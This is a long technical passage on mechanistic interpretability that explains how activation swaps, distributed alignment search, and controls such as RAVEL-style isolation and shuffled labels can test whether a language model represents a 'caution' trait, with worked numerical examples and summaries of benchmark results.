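The base run keeps its own folder and layout, so copying T = 1 into it should make the assistant list the files and ask first, which is option A. Neither run gave A originally. Copying a stored answer letter instead would leave the output at B.

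The table shows what different swaps would do to the same base, depending on the source.

| Source | Source's own answer | Output if the swap copies the trait | Output if it copies the answer letter | Output if it copies the layout | Output if it copies nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, A marks the cautious option | B | B | B | B | B |
| Bold, B marks the cautious option | A | B | A | A | B |
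| Cautious, A marks the cautious option | A | A | A | B | B |
| Cautious, B marks the cautious option | B | A | B | A | B |

The most obvious ways to miss the trait are to swap activations that don't affect the answer and to swap so many that the source's answer is carried over too. If the base and the source have different traits but both answer B, either mistake leaves the output at B, while the trait model predicts A. One such pair can therefore expose either mistake. If a cautious source had the same layout as the base, an output of A would show only that the swap carried something over, which might be the letter rather than the trait.

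These pairs are not sufficient by themselves. A swap would also produce A if it copied the layout, because the bold assistant would then treat A as the bold option, or if it merely disturbed the network and made it pick the other letter. Using bold sources with the opposite layout tests for both problems, because the trait model predicts that the answer stays B.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a similar pair in which the hypothesized variable is the position of the correct option. The base prompt contains the statement that coconuts are brown, a question about their color, and four options labeled X, C, P and A. "Brown" is the second option, so the answer is C. In the source prompt, the correct option is fourth among K, B, Q and D, so the answer is D. Swapping the position should change the base answer to A, the label of the fourth option in the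 base prompt. Because the two prompts use different labels, the output would be different if the swap had no effect (C) or only copied the source's letter (D). Labeling the source's options C and D could improve the caution example in the same way.

### A correct network that fails a swap

A network can answer every input correctly and still fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should output "true" only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons compute, with rounded weights,

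H1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

H2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

and the output is "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is greater than 0.

| x1, x2 | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The high-level model stores the first input in a variable V1 and the second in V2, and outputs "true" if both are true. Suppose the alignment pairs V1 with H1 and V2 with H2, the base is (0, 1), and the source is (1, 1). Swapping V1 makes both variables true, so the predicted output is "true". In the network, H1 becomes 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the output is "false". This counterexample rules out a constructive abstraction under this alignment, although the other 15 swaps of H1 all give the predicted output.

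The swap fails because H1 depends on the second input as well as the first. When the second input is 1, it lowers H1 by 0.34. In the source run, the first input offsets this by raising H2 by 0.34. In the base run, the first input is 0, so the swap brings in the lowered H1 without the offsetting increase in H2.

A neuron in a language model might likewise respond mostly to caution and slightly to the layout. The failure counts against pairing V1 with H1, but not yet against the high-level model, because the network may represent V1 along a direction that combines the two neurons. Researchers therefore usually learn which directions to swap.

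### How a swap differs from steering

Steering can provide evidence that one internal direction affects behavior in many situations. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) steered a model up and down on each of the Big Five personality traits while it made choices in varied situations. For all five traits, the choices shifted in the expected order, and the model gave valid answers about as often as without steering. A trait variable should affect behavior this broadly. But the experimenters chose the steering strength themselves and predicted only how three conditions would be ordered.

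The result can depend on the strength of the intervention. In a pilot, *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the terse nurse toward the anxious bootcamp graduate by adding a fixed vector, scaled to different strengths. At strength 1 the text still sounded like the nurse, at 2 it sounded like the graduate, and at 4 it degenerated into repeated words. The pilot had only one sample per setting, but the same pattern appeared with two other target characters.

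A swap doesn't require choosing a strength, because the source run determines the new value. If the activation's component along the swapped direction is 1.2 in the source run and −0.7 in the base run, the swap changes the base run's component by 1.9. If the source run's component is −0.6, the change is only 0.1. Steering would add the same vector in both cases, and would add it even to a run that was already cautious. If steering results in a value that no input produces, that value doesn't correspond to any value of T, so the high-level model makes no prediction about it.

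Researchers can also predict specific cases in which a swap should change nothing. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested such a prediction by copying activations from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly into a prompt where the constraint applies and into a control prompt without it. To pass, the patch had to shift the model toward the right answer by more than 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7 in the odds) in the first case and by no more than 1 nat in either direction in the control. Muratore and Mathis include the same idea in their rule for the expected answer. Swapping a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not the answer to a question about its language. To test a caution variable, researchers could add factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, that a bold assistant and a cautious one should answer alike.

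### Which positions to swap

A language model has many more places to swap activations than an arithmetic network with a few neurons. A prompt that describes an assistant and a situation may contain hundreds of tokens, and information about the trait can move between tokens from one layer to the next.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced part of this movement in Llama 3.2 1B. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student". They selected questions it got right with one persona and wrong with the other, then patched the output of one component at a time. Each layer has an attention component, which draws information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Patching the first layer's MLP at the persona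 word alone had nearly as much effect as patching it at every position. In later MLPs, the effect of patching only that word soon fell to almost nothing, while patching attention in layers 9 to 11 had a consistently large effect. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs add information to the persona word's representation, and that attention in the middle layers then picks it up.

A test of caution could fail because it swaps activations in too early or too late a layer. In the first layers, the activation at the last position of the prompt may not yet contain information about the trait. In the last layers, the activations at the words of the description may still contain this information, but it has already reached the positions that determine the answer. Researchers have to try several combinations of layer and position before concluding anything from a failure.

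Swapping activations is harder when prompts differ in length, because their tokens don't line up. Poonia and Jain avoided this problem by changing a single token, so that every position in one prompt had an exact counterpart in the other. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, also patched only the prompt positions that had changed. But a trait test needs varied descriptions, because a single pair of words cannot distinguish a trait variable from a copied word. "You are cautious" and the story about the lost client data have no token-by-token match. One solution is to swap at a point that every prompt shares, such as the last token before the answer. Another is to pad the descriptions with neutral text until they have equal length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows that source and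 base positions don't have to correspond. It took activations from every token of a written-out chain of reasoning and put each into the final position of a prompt that asked only for the answer.

### The description that stays in the prompt

In the high-level model, setting T = 1 completely overrides the description that normally determines the trait. Swapping activations at one position in a network rarely does. The base prompt still describes the assistant as bold, the activations at those words are unchanged, and later layers can use them again through attention. A network that does have a trait variable might therefore recompute the old value and answer B.

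The experiments with the nurse and the graduate show how strong this effect can be. The researchers kept the nurse's description in the prompt and pushed the activations at layer 24 or 28 toward the graduate at every generated token. In their main setup, the activations moved back by 98 to 100% of each push before the next one, in nearly the opposite direction. The model kept writing things like "I'm a nurse, not a baker." A change at layer 28 doesn't affect lower layers, so the network computes the next token's activations up to that layer from the text alone, and the text still describes a nurse. The movement back should therefore not be read as active resistance by the network.

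The researchers had more success with the *K/V cache*, which stores the key and value vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. In selected layers, they replaced the nurse's cache with one from a run with the graduate's description, which also removed the stored traces of the nurse's description from those layers. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the graduate's typical phrases per 100 words, compared with 0.3 for layers 1 to 8. These results come from one model, one pair of characters and ten samples per condition.

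For a trait test, it helps to put the situation before the description. If the descriptions have equal length, researchers can then swap the chosen part of the activations at every position from the description onward. Later positions then can't draw on an unmodified description, and the swap still comes after the situation, as the test for separate habits requires.

### Swapping once or throughout a reply

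In the caution example, the first generated token is the answer, so one swap is enough. In a longer reply, each new token requires another run through the network, and researchers must decide whether to repeat the swap.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched activations only during the pass over the prompt. Repeating the patch during generation would have put activations recorded from the prompt onto every generated token. Patching only the prompt can still affect later tokens, because the layers above the patch compute their keys and values from the patched activations, and these stay in the cache. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) instead patched the latest token at one chosen generation step and let the model continue from there.

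After a single swap, the text the model generates can prolong the effect. Generated tokens become part of the context for later activations, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out. Suppose a swapped run opens with "Before I delete anything, let me check" and remains careful for three paragraphs. The trait value may have persisted, or the model may have just continued a careful text. Researchers can check by placing the same opening in an unmodified bold run. If the rest of that run is just as careful, the opening words are enough to explain the carefulness.

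Repeating the swap at every step may instead copy the source's words along with its trait. The replacement cache in the nurse experiment came from a run in which the graduate had already written a reply. As a control, the researchers gave both runs the same generated words, so that only the descriptions differed. Replacing layers 9 to 20 then moved a late layer's activations toward the graduate almost as far as before (3.60 compared with 3.83 on their scale). The copied words therefore don't account for the whole internal shift, but the control is less informative about behavior because the text became more repetitive. For a first test of a trait variable, swapping once and scoring the model's first decision is simpler.

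### Scoring the output

When the options are lettered, researchers compare the probabilities of the letters, but they should also check the letters' total probability. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, a model gives 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the other three letters. The total is 0.85, and C's share of it is 0.82. If a swap in the caution example left A ahead of B but reduced their total from 0.95 to 0.10, the network would usually write something other than A or B, and counting the output as a cautious answer would be misleading.

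Whole replies can be scored without sampling if the researchers write them in advance. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so that a long number doesn't count only by its first token. The margin M is the score of one answer minus the score of the other. For caution, M could be the score of "I'll list the files and ask first" minus the score of "I'll delete the folder at once". The effect of the swap is then

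R = (M_swapped − M_bold) / (M_cautious − M_bold)

If the margin is −4 in the bold run, 6 in a cautious run and 1 after the swap, then R = 5/10 = 0.5, half of the full change. The cautious run in this formula should be the base prompt with a cautious description, not the source run, which may concern a different situation.

Sampled free text needs a judge, usually another language model. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) had a judge rate replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100 and gave refusals a separate label. This label matters especially for caution, because a model that refuses everything could otherwise be rated very cautious. The high-level model predicts a cautious or a bold reply rather than a number, so researchers need to choose the cutoff score between the two before the swaps. They also need to draw several samples for each pair, and they should mix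 in replies from unmodified runs without telling the judge which are which.

Damaged text can also score high. In the nurse experiment, the phrases that identified the graduate included "um", "sorry" and "three months". Replacing the cache in every layer produced the most of them, 24.8 per 100 words, partly because the model kept repeating "three months". The researchers therefore don't claim to have controlled the model's persona in its behavior. A swap that made a model repeat "be careful" could inflate a judge's caution score in the same way. Scoring an action that a program can check is safer, where possible. In the folder situation, researchers could give the model a file tool and record whether it deletes anything before the user replies.

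## Searching for the directions that carry the trait

The small network that fails the test when researchers swap one neuron passes when they swap the activation along a direction that combines both neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions from examples. It is useful when researchers have a high-level model but don't know how the network stores that model's variables, as is usually the case with traits.

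### A swap that works after a change of axes

A network can spread a variable over many neurons because the next layer mostly works with weighted sums of their values. That layer can compute the amount along a direction that combines several neurons as easily as it can use the value of a single neuron. Researchers also regularly find neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts.

In the small network, the weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. The hidden vector h = (H1, H2) is

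h = x1 (0.94, 0.34) + x2 (−0.34, 0.94)

The first input changes h only along the direction u = (0.94, 0.34), and the second changes it only along a perpendicular direction. The component of h along u, u·h, therefore equals x1.

The failed swap used the base (0, 1), with h = (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1), with h = (0.60, 1.28). The amount along u is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Swapping this amount means adding 1 × u to the base vector, which gives (−0.34 + 0.94, 0.94 + 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is "true", as the high-level model predicts. The new swap also correctly gives "true" with (1, 0) as the source, even though the original base and source runs both output "false".

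With these axes, every swap gives the predicted output, so the high-level model was right all along.

### Learning the rotation

In a language model, nobody knows the angle in advance. DAS uses a rotation matrix R, which re-expresses a vector along new axes at right angles to one another without changing its length. Let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors of the base and source runs at the chosen place. The swapped vector is

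h_new = R⁻¹ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_b + m ∘ R h_s]

Here m is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each of the k coordinates to swap, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The inverse R⁻¹ rotates the result back to the network's own axes. The k chosen axes span a *subspace*, a set of directions that researchers can swap without changing the others. With a single axis u, the formula reduces to h_b + (u·h_s − u·h_b) u, which is the calculation above.

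For the caution example, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Freeze the network's weights and the high-level model, so that only R can change.
2. Choose a layer, a position and a subspace size k, and start with a random R.
3. Pick a base and a source, and work out which answer the high-level model gives for the base with the source's trait value.
4. Run both inputs up to the chosen place and record h_b and h_s.
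5. Rotate both vectors, replace k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
6. Let the network finish the base run from h_new, and read off the probability of the predicted answer.
7. Compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, and adjust R slightly in the direction that reduces it (gradient descent).
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with many pairs, then count correct outputs on pairs that played no part in the training.

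If the predicted answer is A, the loss is 3.0 when the network gives A a probability of 0.05 after the swap, and 0.1 when that probability is 0.90. The count in the last step gives the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

The network's weights stay fixed during this process, but the rotation is fitted to the hypothesis under test, whereas an ordinary swap of a neuron involves no fitting. This fitting is more of a concern when k is large. One direction would be enough to carry a trait with two values, and every further direction leaves room for something else, such as the wording of the description. Researchers could start with k = 1 and add directions only if accuracy on new pairs improves. They also shouldn't interpret the k axes individually, since rotating the axes within the subspace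 doesn't change the swap.

### Learning how many directions to swap

Trying every k from 1 to 4,096 would require 4,096 separate searches at every layer and position. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. They put the rotated coordinates in a fixed order and learn a boundary b. For a single variable, coordinate i then gets approximately the weight

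m_i = sigmoid((b − i) / β)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the boundary is. With b = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 80 has a weight of 0.88, coordinate 100 has 0.50 and coordinate 120 has 0.12. Coordinate 80 therefore takes 88% of its new value from the source and 12% from the base. These gradual weights allow gradient descent to move the boundary. During training, β shrinks toward 0 and each weight approaches 0 or 1. The researchers round the weights for the final evaluation, so each coordinate comes entirely from one run.

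Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. One high-level model had a variable for whether the amount was above the lower price, and another added a variable for whether it was below the upper price. At the best layer and position, these models reached accuracies of 0.90 and 0.86. Two alternatives, one based on the midpoint and one that stored the price range as a unit, reached 0.70 and 0.72. A random rotation scored about 0.50 for the first two models and 0.60 for the alternatives.

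In successful searches, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the activation vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. That is large for a yes-or-no variable, so the learned size is a poor guide to how many directions the variable needs.

The transfer tests are the most useful part of this experiment for research on traits. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested the frozen rotation with the range 2.51 to 5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. They also tested putting irrelevant text before the instructions and asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", and the best accuracy was 0.83 in both cases. With the new answer words, the alignment got worse mainly in the top layers at the last position, just before the network answers. A caution subspace should also keep working when the options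 have labels other than A and B. If it failed only near the output, that would suggest the swap there had copied an answer word.

### The first experiments and a subspace that came apart

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on two tasks with obvious high-level models. In hierarchical equality, a small network receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if both pairs are equal or neither is. For example, the output should be "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The high-level model computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. If the base is (A, B, C, C) and the source has an equal left pair, replacing the base's left variable with the source's should change the output from "false" to "true".

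The best alignment DAS learned for this model reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of adjacent neurons reached 0.60, where guessing would give about 0.50. The search was limited to adjacent neurons because trying every group is infeasible in larger networks. For example, there are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to choose 32 neurons out of 768. In the third layer, DAS reached at most 0.53, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer, so searching only that layer would have missed the variable.

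In the other task, a fine-tuned BERT language model had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. A negation reverses the relation between the sentences, so the high-level model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 1.00, this time in layer 9, including when it aligned only the variable for the relation between the words.

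Geiger and colleagues then froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the subspace, looking for a smaller part that held the identity of one word. Suppose the base compares "car" with "vehicle", which it implies. Swapping only the second word for "taxi" should break the implication, because not every car is a taxi. The smaller parts reached 0.97 to 0.98 accuracy on this kind of swap. A subspace that stored only "implies" or "does not imply" could not support that result, since the relation between "car" and "taxi" appears in neither run. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same test on the equality network stayed at chance, about 0.51, so that network had computed whether the objects were equal.

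All these scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, and they are the best of three training runs. The contrast between the two networks is still large, but it appears only with the second rotation, since the first scored 1.00 in both.

A "caution" subspace could come apart in the same way. It might hold the wording of the persona description, from which later layers work out how to act. To test this, researchers need descriptions in which caution depends on a combination of words:

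| Description | Trait value |
|---|---|
| You are always careful | 1 (cautious) |
| You are never careless | 1 (cautious) |
| You are always careless | 0 (bold) |
| You are never careful | 0 (bold) |

Researchers would first learn a subspace for caution, then freeze it and train a second rotation within it to swap only the adjective. For example, the base could be "never careless" and the source "always careful". Both assistants are cautious, but putting the source's adjective into the base's description gives "never careful", so the answer should become bold. If the subspace contained only the degree of caution, its values would be the same in both runs, and swapping any part of it could not produce this change. High accuracy for the second rotation on new pairs would therefore mean that the subspace holds parts of the description.

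That result would not exclude a trait variable in a later layer. Geiger and colleagues reported the split only for layer 9, and a later layer might represent the relation between the words as a single value. Researchers who find that a caution subspace splits should repeat both steps in later layers before abandoning the trait variable.

### Checking that other traits stay the same

A swap can change caution as predicted but also change much else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures both effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For example, copying the subspace for a city's continent from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris should change the model's output for Paris's continent to Asia but leave its output for the language spoken there as French.

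The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as predicted. The *Isolate* score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) / 2

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B once on cities and other entities absent from training and once on new prompt wordings. DAS scored 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new wordings. *Whole-state patching*, which copies the entire activation vector at the chosen place and learns nothing, scored 40.5% and 39.5%. A swap that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would fail nearly every Cause test and pass every Isolate test. DAS was therefore only slightly better than leaving the network alone, and whole-state patching was worse.

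Ordinary DAS is trained only on swaps that should change the answer. Swapping the subspace it learned for continents also changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second loss term for questions about other attributes, whose answers should stay the same. This *multi-task DAS* scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new wordings, but it still couldn't separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The layer also mattered, with the Isolate score for the country attribute rising from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

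For a trait test, the descriptions could set three traits independently. The base assistant might be bold, warm and brief, and the source assistant cautious, cold and wordy. The prompts would ask what to do with the old folder, how to greet a returning customer, whether to explain a recipe in one sentence or a full page, and what the capital of France is. If only caution is swapped, the base assistant should list the folder's files and ask before deleting them. It should still greet the customer warmly, choose the one-sentence recipe and answer "Paris". The length of the folder reply would not be a fair test of brevity, because listing files and asking first takes more words than announcing a deletion.

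Researchers should report these results separately as well as averaging them. A swap that copied the entire persona would have a Cause score of 100% but an Isolate score of 33%, because it would change warmth and length every time and preserve only the factual answer. The average of 67% would be misleadingly high, since the swap did not isolate the trait at all. Factual questions inflate the Isolate score because almost any swap between personas would leave their answers unchanged.

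If researchers train with the second loss term, they should also hold some traits out of training, because a subspace trained to leave warmth and length unchanged may still change humor or formality. If no method separates caution from, say, conscientiousness, the network may represent them together, as it seems to do with a city's country and language. The high-level model would then need one broader variable in place of two.

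### Benchmark results and recent uses

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with other ways of finding a variable in a network. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in parentheses. "Selected neurons" is a method that learns which entries of the activation vector to swap but doesn't rotate the vector.

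| Variable | Network | DAS | Selected neurons | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, color questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the correct option, color questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
| Carried digit in two-digit addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |
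| Carried digit in two-digit addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 29 (35) |

DAS was the best method overall. Mueller and colleagues consider this unsurprising because it was the only method that used the high-level model to learn the directions themselves. The results for the position of the correct option are the most relevant to traits. As in the caution example, the test includes pairs for which copying the variable and copying the answer letter lead to different outputs. Whole-state patching can copy the letter perfectly in some layers but does much worse with the position, where the learned directions help most.

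A variable that seems obvious to people may not exist in the network. For example, people add 17 and 25 by carrying a one, but DAS found only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the networks may not use one, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

Two 2026 studies used DAS for more abstract properties. In one, *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked seven language models whether sentences like "The welcome is warm" were literal or metaphorical. Subspaces of 16 or 32 dimensions, shared across eight kinds of adjectives such as those for temperature, taste and texture, reached accuracies between 0.64 and 0.84. The researchers also trained a separate subspace for each kind of adjective. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shared subspace was more accurate than the separate ones on new sentences for all eight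 kinds. For adjectives of depth, its accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.34 for the separate subspace.

The shared subspace had the advantage of more training examples. When Li and colleagues trained it on only 255 examples in Gemma 2 9B, it still did at least as well as the specialized subspaces for six of the eight kinds of adjectives. Someone testing for general caution would want the same comparison, with folders, payments and forecasts in place of kinds of adjectives. But the shared subspace was trained on sentences of every kind, so the result doesn't show transfer to a kind left out of training.

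The task also had nothing like the layout variable. The correct answer for a metaphorical sentence was always "metaphoric", so a swap that copied a prepared answer would also have passed. Li and colleagues also used the subspace in a task where the models explained in free text what the adjective meant. The best results required multiplying the intervention by 5, and it still changed the explanation as intended only 9 to 47% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the change. This is some evidence of a more general representation of metaphor, though an intervention scaled up this much is closer to steering than to a swap.

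Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how models choose a pronoun for someone whose pronoun the text has already given. A model might retrieve the pronoun introduced with that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about the person's occupation. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each hypothesis in all six models the researchers searched. If they had tested only one hypothesis, they could easily have taken it for the whole explanation.

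They then froze each subspace and tested it on pairs designed for the other hypotheses. In Gemma 2 9B, the subspace for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on its own pairs and 0.12 and 0.00 on the pairs for the other two hypotheses. The other two subspaces were much harder to tell apart. On pairs meant to isolate the introduced pronoun, the stereotype subspace scored 0.70, higher than the 0.51 for the introduced pronoun's own subspace. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two subspaces overlap. One could test caution against rival hypotheses in the same way, by learning one subspace for caution and another for general good behavior, then testing each on situations like the soccer game, where the two call for different answers.

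### Training and testing on different situations and wordings

A trait variable should work in situations and with descriptions that the search never used. The four situations of the caution example are too few to test this. With 20 situations and 20 descriptions, researchers could split them in the same proportions as RAVEL, using ten of each to train the rotation, five to choose the layer, the position and k, and five for a single final test. The descriptions should range from plain adjectives to job descriptions and stories about past mistakes. Some pairs should have the same trait value but different layouts, so that the rotation doesn't learn to change the answer every time.

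RAVEL tests new entities and new wordings separately, and a trait test should do the same with situations and descriptions. If accuracy falls only in new situations, the subspace probably holds habits tied to the training situations, whereas a drop only with new descriptions probably means it holds traces of particular wordings. Researchers can also divide the situations by type, training on actions that are hard to undo and testing on claims that go beyond the evidence. Success would count against the idea that caution consists of two narrower traits. A random split can't provide this evidence, because both types would appear in the training set.

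Researchers should run the whole search several times with different random seeds, since gradient descent can find different rotations. Geiger et al. and Wu et al. reported the best of three runs. That makes sense when the question is whether a good alignment exists, but the spread across runs shows how reliably the method finds one. Researchers can also check whether the runs found the same subspace. If the columns of U and V are the k axes found in two runs, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions, or about 0.004 for 16 directions out of 4,096. High accuracy with little overlap would mean that the search had not identified a single subspace for the trait.

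Finally, researchers need to know how well DAS does when there is no trait to find, because it can reach substantial accuracy even in an untrained network. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks, replaced the correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", trained DAS again, and subtracted the control score from the original one to get a measure called *selectivity*. This gives one control for an entire task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that whole-state patching provides a control at each layer and position, which matters because a learned swap can have a larger effect than copying the whole state there.

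For traits, the corresponding control is to shuffle the labels. Researchers assign T = 1 to a random half of the descriptions and repeat the search with the same settings. DAS may well succeed on the ten training descriptions, because a flat boundary can almost always divide ten points in a space of thousands of dimensions into any two groups. Its accuracy on new descriptions should fall to about 50%, because the random labels are unrelated to what the descriptions mean. Suppose the real labels give 95% on the training descriptions and 88% on new ones, while the shuffled labels give 90% and 51%. The 5-point difference on the training descriptions is weak evidence about caution, but the 37-point difference on new ones is hard to explain unless the subspace carries something that the cautious descriptions have in common.

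A subspace that passes these tests can then serve, without further training, for the swap from the default assistant into a bold run.

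## What a partial accuracy score means

Most accuracies in published swap experiments fall between chance and 100%. Geiger and colleagues consider perfect scores unlikely for networks that have learned complex tasks, so anyone testing for a trait variable should expect a score like 78%. That score could come from a good hypothesis with scattered exceptions, from one that is exactly right about some inputs and wrong about the rest, or even from a swap that has no effect, if the hypothesis predicts no change for most pairs.

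### An average over chosen pairs

Let D be the set of base and source pairs that the researchers run. With N for the network, H for the high-level model and Z for the swapped activations, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[τ(N(b; do(Z = Z(s)))) = H(b; do(T = T(s)))]

The sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in D. The function τ turns the network's output probabilities into an answer, and each term is 1 if this answer matches the prediction and 0 otherwise.

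An exact causal abstraction either holds or fails. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines an approximate version in which researchers choose a measure of similarity between the predicted and actual results, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities. IIA is the special case that counts exact matches, draws the interventions from D and takes the mean. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter version that takes the largest error instead of the mean. If a network's caution works as predicted except when it is about to delete files, its mean score could be excellent even though its worst case is a complete failure. Someone relying on that caution may care more about the worst case.

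The score can also differ from accuracy on the task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and the high-level model has two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong output, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.8 means that swapping activations between a pair of inputs drawn from D has an 80% chance of producing the predicted answer. It is not the probability that the trait variable exists, because choosing different pairs can change the score without changing the network. The score also doesn't measure how cautious the network is. A network that behaves boldly in nearly all ordinary use could score 100% if its rare cautious behavior depends on the swapped activations as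 predicted.

### Scores in the caution example

Suppose the unmodified network gives all 16 answers that the trait model predicts, and researchers draw the base and the source independently at random from the 16 inputs. Half of the pairs then differ in trait value, and half differ in layout. Counting the successful swaps gives these accuracies, in percent:

| What the swap copies | Same trait, same layout | Same trait, different layout | Different trait, same layout | Different trait, different layout | All pairs |
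|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The answer letter | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| The layout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A habit for one situation | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 |
| One of two narrower traits | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

A swap that copies nothing leaves the base input's answer unchanged, which is what the trait model predicts whenever both inputs have the same trait value. A swap that copies only the answer letter also gives the predicted answer whenever the two inputs have the same layout. If A always marked the cautious option, all layouts would match, and copying the letter would score 100%.

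If the model has separate habits for folders, payments, medicines and forecasts, a swap changes the answer only when the base and the source have the same situation. A quarter of the pairs do, and they all pass. The other pairs keep their original answers, half of which are right because the base and the source happen to have the same trait value. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%. Accuracy is only 25% on *trait-differing pairs*, in which the base and the source have different trait values. If the model instead has two separate traits, reluctance to act and reluctance to assert, each covers two of the four situations, so swaps work for half of the pairs. Accuracy is then 75% overall and 50% on trait-differing pairs.

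These totals depend heavily on the share of pairs that differ in trait. If only 10% did, a swap that copied nothing would score 90%, and a network with separate habits would score 92.5%. Researchers still need same-trait pairs to catch swaps that merely disturb the network.

For real networks, researchers have to measure what an irrelevant swap would score. Muratore and Mathis did this on the MIB benchmark tasks by swapping random subspaces of the same size as the learned ones. Random swaps scored 33% for the position of the correct option and 26% for the carried digit in addition. For the letter of the correct option, they averaged 16% across layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 7% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The 35% that DAS reached for the carried digit in Gemma's best layer is therefore only 9 points above the score for a random subspace. A score of 35% for the letter would have been well above the random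 score.

Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of drawing source inputs can leave out crucial cases, and that the choice of source partly defines the task. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces Mary and John, then describes John giving something away, and the network should name Mary as the recipient. If the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests the network's preference for Mary over a random person, which is a different task from producing the right name. Published scores for a trait should therefore come with the distribution of pairs, the scores of swaps that copy nothing or the wrong thing, and a breakdown by trait, layout and situation.

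### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

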